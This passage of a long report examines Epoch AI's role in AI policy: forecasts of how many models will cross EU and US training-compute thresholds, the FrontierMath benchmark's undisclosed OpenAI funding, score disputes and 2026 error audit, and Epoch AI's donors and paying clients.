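Delay in years = log(leader's compute ÷ smaller developer's compute) ÷ log(growth per year)

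A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years behind, or about 17 months. Each further factor of ten adds another 17 months. GPT-4, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, and Grok 3, with 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025, fit fivefold growth almost exactly. Extending the line through them gives these dates:

| Threshold | Largest run | A tenth of it | A hundredth | A thousandth |
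|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | Mid-2025 | Early 2027 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Early 2024 | Mid-2025 | Early 2027 | Mid-2028 |

The dates are approximate because training compute rises in jumps. Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10^26, came out about a year after the trend line passed that level. Still, on this trend a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute will pass the EU's threshold for "systemic risk" in early 2027. If compute grew fourfold a year, each tenfold increase would take 20 months instead of 17.

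The calculation fails if the largest training runs stop growing. If they are still the size of Grok 4's, which remains the largest known, a developer with a hundredth of that compute will remain below both thresholds.

### Forecasts of how many models the laws will cover

Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its method has three steps:

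1. Project the largest training run of each year from spending on hardware, the performance of chips per dollar and the length of the run. In the median scenario, compute grows 4.6-fold a year.
2. Take the way compute has been spread across notable models since 2010, relative to the largest run, and adjust it for the number of models expected near the top.
3. Draw as many models from this distribution as developers are likely to publish that year, and count those above the threshold.

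Epoch AI combined different assumptions into three scenarios:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | Above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | About 80 | 528 |

Each scenario has an 80 percent interval, but the interval leaves out uncertainty about spending, the number of models and how many of them are near the top. The spread between scenarios therefore better reflects Epoch AI's uncertainty. The scenarios also rely partly on judgment. Epoch AI consulted forecasts by 13 of its own staff, and it cut the median cost of the largest cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion because the higher figure implied that the cluster would use an implausible amount of electricity.

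The analysts tested the method by using only data up to 2022 to predict how many models would pass each of four high thresholds in 2024. Their predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when they used only data up to 2019. An error of 8.5 is reasonable for a forecast based on data from before GPT-3, but even an error of five is large for a threshold that only a handful of models pass in a year.

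Erben and colleagues also used Epoch AI's data to forecast the total number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026. Their forecast ranges from 25 to 2,007. The low end was already below the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and the high end is hard to believe, since even Epoch AI's aggressive scenario has only 310 notable models of any size released in 2030. The range reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to give a regulator much help in deciding how many people to hire.

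The forecasts are also getting harder to check. Epoch AI expected about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, and by July 2025 it had identified three in its published estimates. Developers disclose so little that the number of models a law covers could grow quickly while the number outsiders can identify barely changes.

### The case against compute thresholds

Critics think that compute thresholds cover some models they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, cites Epoch AI's forecast as evidence that they cover too many. If a law meant for a handful of systems covers hundreds, developers of fairly harmless models will have to pay for audits and reports. Thresholds can also miss capable models because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Developers can also train a small model to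 imitate a large one (distillation) or let a model do more computation when it answers a question. As a result, two equally capable models may face different rules.

A small amount of extra training can matter too. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, a refined version of Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of its post-training took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model, and raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. A threshold based on total compute would not register this modest gain. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would stop working if developers moved most of their effort to improvements that need so little compute, though they saw no sign of this when they wrote.

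The main defense of compute thresholds is that regulators need a way to choose which models to examine, and compute is a better basis for that choice than the alternatives. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier work with the same main title as the JRC study, argues that compute is related to capability and risk, that a developer can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A benchmark score has none of these advantages before training, because there is no model to test. Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, so the two works are not independent defenses of the idea.

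This reply deals fairly well with harmless models above the threshold, at least in the EU, where a developer can contest the presumption. It is weaker on dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model, but first it has to notice that the model exists and is unusually capable, which the threshold was meant to make easier.

People also disagree about what a threshold is for. If algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient each year (the central estimate in the previous section), a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2026 should match one that would have needed about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023, or about nine times the training compute of GPT-4. A regulator who wants to examine every model above a fixed level of capability should therefore lower the threshold over time, while one who wants to examine only the leading models should raise it.

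The Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" fits the second aim, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. But a model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one. It becomes less concerning only if society has adapted in the meantime, for example by using AI to improve its defenses. Erben and colleagues think this could happen but acknowledge that researchers understand little about how capability relates to systemic risk.

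### Whether to raise the EU's threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The size of the EU's evaluation unit gives this argument some force. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit had 36 people, about one for each model on Epoch AI's list a year earlier.

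Raising the threshold once would solve the problem only temporarily. Epoch AI's median forecast is that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027. The JRC study therefore recommends reviewing the threshold every six months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the threshold would have to rise about 2.2-fold at each review to keep pace.

Another option in the study is to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, this would put the EU's threshold at 5 × 10^25. An uncertain estimate by Epoch AI would then help determine what the law requires of every other developer. Erben and colleagues also warn that leading companies could time their disclosures to move the threshold.

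The recommendation conflicts somewhat with Epoch AI's rule against policy recommendations. The study states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an author's employer. But Sevilla runs Epoch AI, and he put his name to a proposal about a threshold whose effects people measure with the institute's data. The proposal may well be right, but a reader who wants a stricter law has some reason to ask whether Epoch AI is as neutral on this question as on others.

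By April 2026, experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

### Did Epoch AI's data influence the thresholds?

The Biden administration and the EU chose their thresholds in 2023, when Epoch AI's database was already public. Officials could have used it to see how much compute the largest models needed, though the timing doesn't show that they did.

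The JRC study would have been a natural place to document a connection, since Sevilla helped write it and the JRC had given scientific support throughout the legislative process. Yet its only explanation for the 10^25 figure is that it was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models of the time. The lack of a documented connection in the study is weak evidence, but it is a reason for caution about claims that Epoch AI's numbers set the threshold.

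Epoch AI was already tracking models above the Commission's 10^23 threshold when the Commission wrote its guidelines. Epoch AI says that the executive order and the AI Act prompted it to do so. It also had a direct route for its advice. The JRC study came out of a pool of 15 outside experts who worked with the EU AI Office from September 2024 to June 2025 and commented on the guidelines. According to a consultation document published by Open Future (2025), the JRC was supplying scientific evidence for the guidelines.

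However, the Commission gives a different reason for the threshold. The Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters are general-purpose, and the Commission considers 10^23 FLOP typical for a model of that size trained on a lot of data. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after concluding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and nonprofits, which it didn't intend to cover.

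The Commission's reasoning is less precise than it appears. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for a model 405 times as large. A developer who followed the older rule of 20 tokens per parameter would use only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The Commission may have had other reasons for preferring a round number that Epoch AI already used, but the guidelines don't show that it did.

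Epoch AI's role in the later debate is much better documented. The JRC study used Epoch AI's data and research to assess how fast compute was growing, how closely compute was related to the performance of 231 language models, whether the two ways of estimating compute agreed, and how many models the Act might cover. If the Commission raises the threshold, Epoch AI's data will have been part of the published case for doing so.

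### Paid advice to governments

Epoch AI has also done paid consulting for some of the officials who deal with these questions. Its funding page lists consultations for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024 and 2025, and "technical consultations" for the EU AI Office in 2026. Its 2025 impact report also names the UK AI Security Institute, which has no entry of its own on the funding page. The institute is part of the department, so both mentions may refer to the same work. The impact report lists the EU AI Office as a 2025 client, which suggests either that the work lasted into 2026 or that one of the dates is wrong.

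The pages don't give the fees for these jobs, the questions that officials asked or the answers they received. By contrast, Epoch AI lists its larger donations with their amounts, in many cases to the dollar. It says that it may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000 and that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants.

One public project, Epoch AI's forecast of how many models will pass the thresholds, shows signs of government involvement. Epoch AI thanked Mayank Adlakha of the UK science department for "support and input throughout the project" but did not say whether the department had paid for any of the work. It published a full account of the method and results.

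Epoch AI's private advice is harder to judge, especially when it goes to the EU AI Office, which enforces the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the Office asked Epoch AI whether a model was above the threshold and the developer disputed the answer, journalists and rival companies would probably check the claim in Epoch AI's public database. They would find an estimate by the same analysts, which would wrongly appear to be independent confirmation.

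Confidential information could create a more difficult problem. If officials showed the analysts a developer's true training compute and Epoch AI's published estimate was wrong, it would have to either leave the error in its database or correct it, and the correction might reveal the confidential figure. There is no public evidence that this has happened. When it chooses clients, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over "publishable outputs", but this safeguard doesn't cover private advice.

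## FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Epoch AI also works for the companies whose progress it measures. Its best-known project, FrontierMath, is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, and OpenAI commissioned 300 of them. When Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, it didn't say that OpenAI had paid for the problems, owned them and could see the solutions. OpenAI's involvement became public six weeks later, on the day the company announced a record score. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained a model on the problems. An audit in 2026 found errors that led Epoch AI to correct or remove 42 percent of the problems, and these errors probably distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did.

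### How the test works

By 2024, the usual mathematics benchmarks had become too easy for the best models, which scored above 90 percent. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), Epoch AI developed a harder test with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields Medal winners and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Job postings offered $300 to $1,000 a problem, depending on quality. The problems had to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have learned the answers from its training data.

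Every problem has an answer that a computer can check, such as a very large whole number or a matrix, and the chance of guessing it should be below 1 percent. A model can reason at length and run Python code to try out ideas. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch AI's script compares that answer with the known solution. Each correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit.

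Checking only the final answer makes grading easy and objective, but a model gets full credit for the right number even if it spotted a pattern in small cases and never proved it. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote one of the hardest problems, said that AI models used to look for numerical shortcuts, according to a Chinese news report, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). In early 2025, a forum post, *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, noted that OpenAI's o3-mini had scored 32 percent on FrontierMath with the help of Python, yet as far as the writer knew, it couldn't solve a single recent International Mathematical Olympiad problem. Olympiad problems require a written proof, which FrontierMath doesn't test.

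Epoch AI sorted the original 300 problems into three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly at the level of hard undergraduate or olympiad problems, Tier 2 is for graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems found early in a research career. The first six models it tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each solved 2 percent or less. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist who looked at some of the research-level problems, said he had no idea how to solve them.

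### What Epoch AI disclosed and when

Neither the announcement on November 8, 2024 nor the first four versions of the accompanying paper mentioned OpenAI. Many readers concluded that only Epoch AI could see the problems. According to one news report, the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, up from a previous record of 2 percent. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without saying that the support was money or that OpenAI could see the problems.

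In mid-January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained publicly that many of the mathematicians still didn't know about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and to keep the problems out of emails and online editors, so they could reasonably conclude that Epoch AI was keeping the problems away from AI companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* brought the complaint to a wider audience.

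Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, apologized within days. He wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the benchmark, and that OpenAI had access to much of the benchmark. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but it had not done so systematically or named the lab. He said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

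Later that month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave a different account of the contract. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, which it requested before the November release and received shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

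The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's name and the details of the deal, but they differ on how much Epoch AI was to blame. Besiroglu's apology suggests that Epoch AI was bound by a bad contract, while the clarification shows that it could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying and didn't. That was the most important fact to disclose, because a mathematician who objected to helping an AI company would have wanted to know it whichever company was paying. Epoch AI could also have delayed the release until OpenAI agreed to be named.

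Epoch AI gave a third account in June 2025, saying that it had disclosed the OpenAI relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. This doesn't quite fit with Besiroglu's statement that Epoch AI never named the lab. Perhaps the later wording was imprecise, or perhaps some contributors learned more than he knew.

### What OpenAI owned and could see

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch AI can test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. Without that permission, it couldn't give Anthropic or Google the same access to make the comparison fairer.

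The main safeguard in the agreement was a holdout set of 50 randomly chosen problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch AI was still finalizing this set when the dispute began. The set did not exist when OpenAI announced the 25 percent score, so Epoch AI could not check the score on problems whose solutions OpenAI hadn't seen.

Besiroglu's apology described the holdout set as though it were already in use, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said at about the same time that the team was still developing it. He personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it yet. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging "muddled". He thought a proper test needed problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance, and withholding only the solutions doesn't meet that requirement.

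Romer's objection has some merit, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems or train its models on similar ones. Both would take considerable work, since a single problem can take a specialist days. A company also receives the questions whenever Epoch AI tests a model on that company's servers. This concerned Epoch AI enough that it ran one DeepSeek model through another provider. Withholding the solutions does protect the benchmark, though less than the phrase "unseen by OpenAI" in Besiroglu's apology implied.

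OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Some commenters urged Epoch AI to get the promise in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that this would help, because outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and developers sometimes train on test problems without noticing. A written promise would still have been better, since an employee who knew that OpenAI had broken it could have pointed to a breach of contract.

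The promise also didn't cover using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Without training on the answers, a company can test many versions on the problems and develop the ones that do best. Suppose ten versions are equally good and each has a one-in-four chance of solving any of 180 problems. The luckiest will score about 30 percent instead of 25. Repeating this selection over many rounds of development could also steer a model toward the kinds of problem in the benchmark. OpenAI staff said the company had neither trained on FrontierMath nor used it to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is more believable because o3 was announced soon after the dataset was created, but no outsider has verified it.

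### Two scores for o3

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and Epoch AI ran its own test. The model solved about 10 percent of the FrontierMath problems, less than half the share OpenAI had announced. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) presented the discrepancy as evidence of gaps in the company's performance claims.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page for the first version of the benchmark, lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. It may also have let the model do more computation on each problem. Finally, it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

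Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-percentage-point gap between the two scores. Their standard errors are about 3 and 2 points, based on 180 and 290 problems respectively.

The difference between the problem sets can't easily explain the whole gap either. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. An equally good released model would have solved roughly the same 45 again, which would have given it almost 16 percent on the larger set of 290 even if it had failed every other problem. Epoch AI left ten public problems out of its test. If all ten had been among the 45, the score would still have been 12 percent.

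More computation probably explains much of the rest. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem from 100,000 tokens to a million, because models kept reaching the old limit. The old limit applied when Epoch AI tested o3 and may have lowered o3's score.

The models may also have differed, since OpenAI's December figure came from a version that the public couldn't use. Glazer attributed a similar gap for o3-mini mostly to OpenAI reporting results for its best internal version. Both o3 scores could therefore be accurate. OpenAI's figure showed what the company could achieve with its best setup, and Epoch AI's showed what the public version could do under a fixed limit. OpenAI's figure has some use for a government worried about what AI developers might soon be able to do, but the government should know that the developer tested its own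 model.

### Hidden funding, unequal access and contaminated scores

People who criticized FrontierMath often treated three charges as one. They need different evidence, and Epoch AI comes out of them differently.

Epoch AI has admitted that it hid the source of the funding from the public and from most contributors. Some mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known. A common worry was that a hard benchmark helps a company improve its models faster, which would trouble someone who had joined to warn the world about AI's progress. The secrecy gave outsiders a good reason to wonder what else Epoch AI wasn't telling them, though it doesn't make any score wrong.

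The charge of unequal access is also true and still applies. No other AI company has the solutions that OpenAI has. OpenAI can study the mistakes its models make and repeat the test whenever it likes, while its competitors have to wait for Epoch AI's results. Epoch AI acknowledged that the arrangement had "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models.

There is much less support for the claim that OpenAI's models had learned the answers. The most direct evidence comes from Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 completely. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from the withheld set. It therefore solved 25 percent of the withheld problems and 11 percent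 of those OpenAI could see. If the model had memorized solutions, it should have done better on the problems OpenAI could see.

Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the result provides no evidence about o3. For the original 300 problems, Epoch AI could compare a model's score on the 50 holdout problems with its score on the other 250, but it had apparently not published such a comparison by March 2025. Even that test would detect only a large effect. If a model solved about a quarter of the problems, the two scores would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

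Anthropic had no special access to FrontierMath, but its Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark in June 2026. It scored 88 percent on Tier 4, compared with about 75 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's access evidently wasn't enough to keep it in the lead, though OpenAI might have scored lower without that access.

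### New rules and an exception

In June 2025, Epoch AI set out rules for future benchmarks. It would keep ownership of them and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by offering access to any company for a fee. It would also tell all contributors who was paying, without being asked, and name the funders when it released a benchmark. Epoch AI now commits more broadly to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with companies.

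Tier 4 came out a month later under the old arrangement, because OpenAI had already commissioned it. It has 50 problems, two of them public. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, typically by spending several weeks on a small research project and turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI did improve the safeguards by withholding both the questions and the solutions for 20 problems from OpenAI, as Romer had asked.

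Epoch AI also received money for the benchmark from funders that don't sell AI models. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an early pilot, and Coefficient Giving, the institute's largest funder, gave $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements. These grants didn't change who owned the 300 problems. Epoch AI's new rules couldn't change the old contract, so FrontierMath, the benchmark that made the institute well known in this field, still doesn't follow them.

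### What the 2026 audit found

OpenAI found more errors than expected in FrontierMath while testing its own models, according to henry. Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to review those problems. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026, so OpenAI paid for at least some of this work.

On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably valid. The final number was higher. On June 12, Epoch AI released a second version with these changes, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

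| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

At the launch in 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported errors in about 1 in 20 problems, based on second reviews of a random sample. The audit found more than eight times as many. Tier 4 and other problems that Epoch AI added later may explain some of the difference, but they can't explain most of it. A more likely reason is that human reviewers have to spend hours or days redoing a problem to find a subtle mistake, whereas by 2026 AI models could solve many of the problems and flag official answers that differed from their own.

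Older scores need care because of these errors. If the official answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit. In January 2026, Epoch AI found an example among its public problems. Several models had given the right answer to the question as written, but it didn't say what its writer had intended. Epoch AI also found that its grading software had rejected correct answers to a Tier 4 problem from five entries, all of them OpenAI models. The test has only 48 problems, so one such mistake changes a score by 2 percentage points.

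Errors may also have misled Epoch AI about how hard its benchmark was. In October 2025, it concluded that less than 70 percent of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, which had solved 57 percent of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67 percent. The errors probably explain part of the apparent limit on what the models could solve.

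A higher score on the second version of FrontierMath doesn't necessarily show that models have improved, because correcting the problems would also raise scores. When Epoch AI released the new version, it wrote in its newsletter that the results showed a significant increase in mathematical ability. To separate the models' improvement from the effect of the corrections, someone has to run the older models on the corrected problems.

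OpenAI's role in the audit is awkward because it paid for both the benchmark and its correction, and one of its models helped choose what to check. But nothing suggests that the corrections favored OpenAI. The screening also used a model from its main competitor, mathematicians made the final decisions, and an Anthropic model came first in the new scores. OpenAI's access to the official answers probably helped the audit, since without it the company would have had trouble telling faulty problems from ones its model had failed to solve.

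The audit could still miss errors that neither screening model detected. Such errors are most likely in the hardest problems, which the models were least able to solve.

### The end of Tier 4

When Epoch AI released Tier 4, the best model scored about 5 percent, and all models together had solved three problems. Epoch AI suggested that some of the problems might remain beyond AI for decades. By October 2025, models had solved nine of the 48 private problems. The total reached 20 in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The same post reports that GPT-5.4 solved one problem after apparently finding a 2011 paper, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

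In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, by which it meant that every problem had at least one correct AI solution. The problem was Pantone's, and he said that this time the model's approach was close to his own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's overall score as 98 percent.

These are the published scores on the 41 private problems in the corrected Tier 4. The last column follows from the percentages:

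| Model | Developer | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | About 75% | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88% or 90.2% | 36 or 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 97.6% | 40 |

The two figures for Fable 5 come from different reports and differ by one problem. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean very little, and the test can no longer measure improvements beyond Astra. The easier tiers are close to that limit too, since Fable 5 scored 87 percent on them in June.

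### Benchmarks without an owner's advantage

Epoch AI's newer mathematics benchmarks use problems that no human had solved when Epoch AI selected them, so there are no solutions to leak. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced the first of these benchmarks in January 2026. The benchmark began with 14 problems and a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. Anyone can read the problems, and a computer program checks whether a proposed solution works, for example by testing whether a polynomial has the required property.

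Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers and promises everyone the same terms. Its 2026 clients include OpenAI, for an "Open Problems Verifier" project. This arrangement follows the 2025 rules because competitors can buy the same access. But AI companies still help finance the benchmark, and a high fee could exclude universities and small developers.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems when Epoch AI first tested it. Epoch AI later confirmed that the model had solved one, according to AI Paper Delta's *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*, and three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then solved the same problem. Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems in July 2026 but also removed two because their verifiers might not recognize a correct solution. It estimates that between 10 and 40 percent of the problems can't be solved in the form it requires.

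For the second benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that they considered difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so the benchmark doesn't need special verifiers. The conjectures and the testing software are public, which removes the advantage that OpenAI had with the original FrontierMath.

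Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. This is some evidence that OpenAI's strength in mathematics doesn't come from its access to FrontierMath, although two successes are a small basis for ranking companies.

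Epoch AI had to correct one of its own mistakes in this test. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the software used an older model's prices and let Astra spend almost twice the intended budget. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and excluded a third success, which had cost $405. They explained the whole problem in the paper, a much better disclosure than contributors to the first FrontierMath got.

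A low score on the new test may understate a model's mathematical ability, because translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Solutions will also enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI plans to exclude the affected problems when it compares models.

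In October 2026, Epoch AI started Benchmark Reviews, a wider effort to assess the quality of AI benchmarks. It learned from FrontierMath how a benchmark can go wrong. It also competes with the organizations whose tests it will judge.

### FrontierMath in reports that officials read

FrontierMath has reached policymakers mostly through summaries of AI progress. Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025 listed it among the new, more demanding benchmarks and said in its highlights that AI systems solved only 2 percent of the problems. This was correct for the models Epoch AI tested at launch. But the Index came out in April 2025, almost four months after OpenAI announced a score of 25 percent and shortly before Epoch AI measured 10 percent for the released o3. An official that spring could have drawn quite different conclusions about AI's ability to reason, depending on which of the three numbers they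 found.

All three numbers also came from the uncorrected problems, so they can't be compared with scores from after June 2026. FrontierMath results feed into the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the other benchmarks reduce the effect of faulty problems. That effect is not reduced when an official quotes a FrontierMath score directly, and the official needs to know the version, the tier and whether Epoch AI or the developer ran the test.

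## Who pays Epoch AI and whether its work is independent

Most of Epoch AI's money comes from philanthropy. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations that Epoch AI lists with amounts. Companies also pay the institute, and the best-known case is OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath. There is little sign that any funder or client has changed a published estimate, but funding has more clearly affected which questions Epoch AI studies.

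### The donations Epoch AI lists

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more on its funding page:

| Donor | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing costs |
| Coefficient Giving | March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Data center tracker |
| Coefficient Giving | April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
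| Coefficient Giving | March 2025 | $70,000 | FrontierMath improvements |
| Coefficient Giving | April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| Coefficient Giving | June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| Survival & Flourishing Fund | October 2026 | $451,000 | General support |
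| Survival & Flourishing Fund | May 2026 | $195,000 | General support |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 | General support |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 | General support |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 | Pilot for a benchmark |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2025 | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024 | $80,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
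| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 | General support |
| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not given | FrontierMath: Open Problems pilot |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 96 percent of the total, or 92 percent without the October 2026 grant. It gave $26.1 million in 2026, more than in the previous four years combined. The October grant is about four and a half times what Epoch AI spent in 2025, though the page doesn't list how many years it covers.

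The page does not give the value of any client contract, but it is more informative than an earlier version, Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, which set the cutoff for donations at $100,000 and named six partners. One of the six was Sentinel Bio. Epoch AI now lists it as a donor, although the work included a private report for Sentinel Bio. Donors and clients are therefore not fully separate groups, and the $80,000 and $85,000 from Sentinel Bio give some idea of what a commissioned study costs.

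### A grant with two dates

For grants listed in both, the funders' records match Epoch AI's on the amounts but not on every date. Epoch AI dates the $4,132,488 grant to April 2024. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates it to February 2025 and says it covers two years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pays for many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends.

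Epoch AI's date for the grant fits better with its accounts. Epoch AI reported raising $10.3 million in 2025, and the other donations listed for that year already total almost $10 million. Adding this grant would bring the total to $14.1 million. The funder may have committed the money in 2024 and recorded a new award when Epoch AI became an independent charity in early 2025.

Epoch AI lists a $188,558 grant from February 2023 as general support, but Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* links to a page where the funder says the grant paid for "worldview investigations", its term for research into the big questions behind its own strategy. The grant was small, but Coefficient Giving used it to pay for answers it wanted for itself.

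### Who the clients are and what they pay

| Type of client | Clients | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Anthropic, Blitzy | Benchmarks, tests of models, research reports |
| Investors | Bridgewater's AIA Labs, Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Consultations, research on reinforcement learning |
| Public bodies | EU AI Office, UK science department, UK research funder ARIA | Consultations, a short study of chips |
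| Nonprofits and universities | EPRI, METR, Stanford's AI Index | Joint reports, a software benchmark |

Five of the 13 clients are AI companies, and they account for nine of the 17 jobs on the list.

Epoch AI's totals allow a rough estimate of what clients pay. The $10.3 million it raised in 2025, from donors and clients together, was 40 percent more than in 2024, so the 2024 total was about $7.4 million. The listed donations for those two years come to $14.2 million:

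Other income = $17.7 million − $14.2 million = $3.5 million

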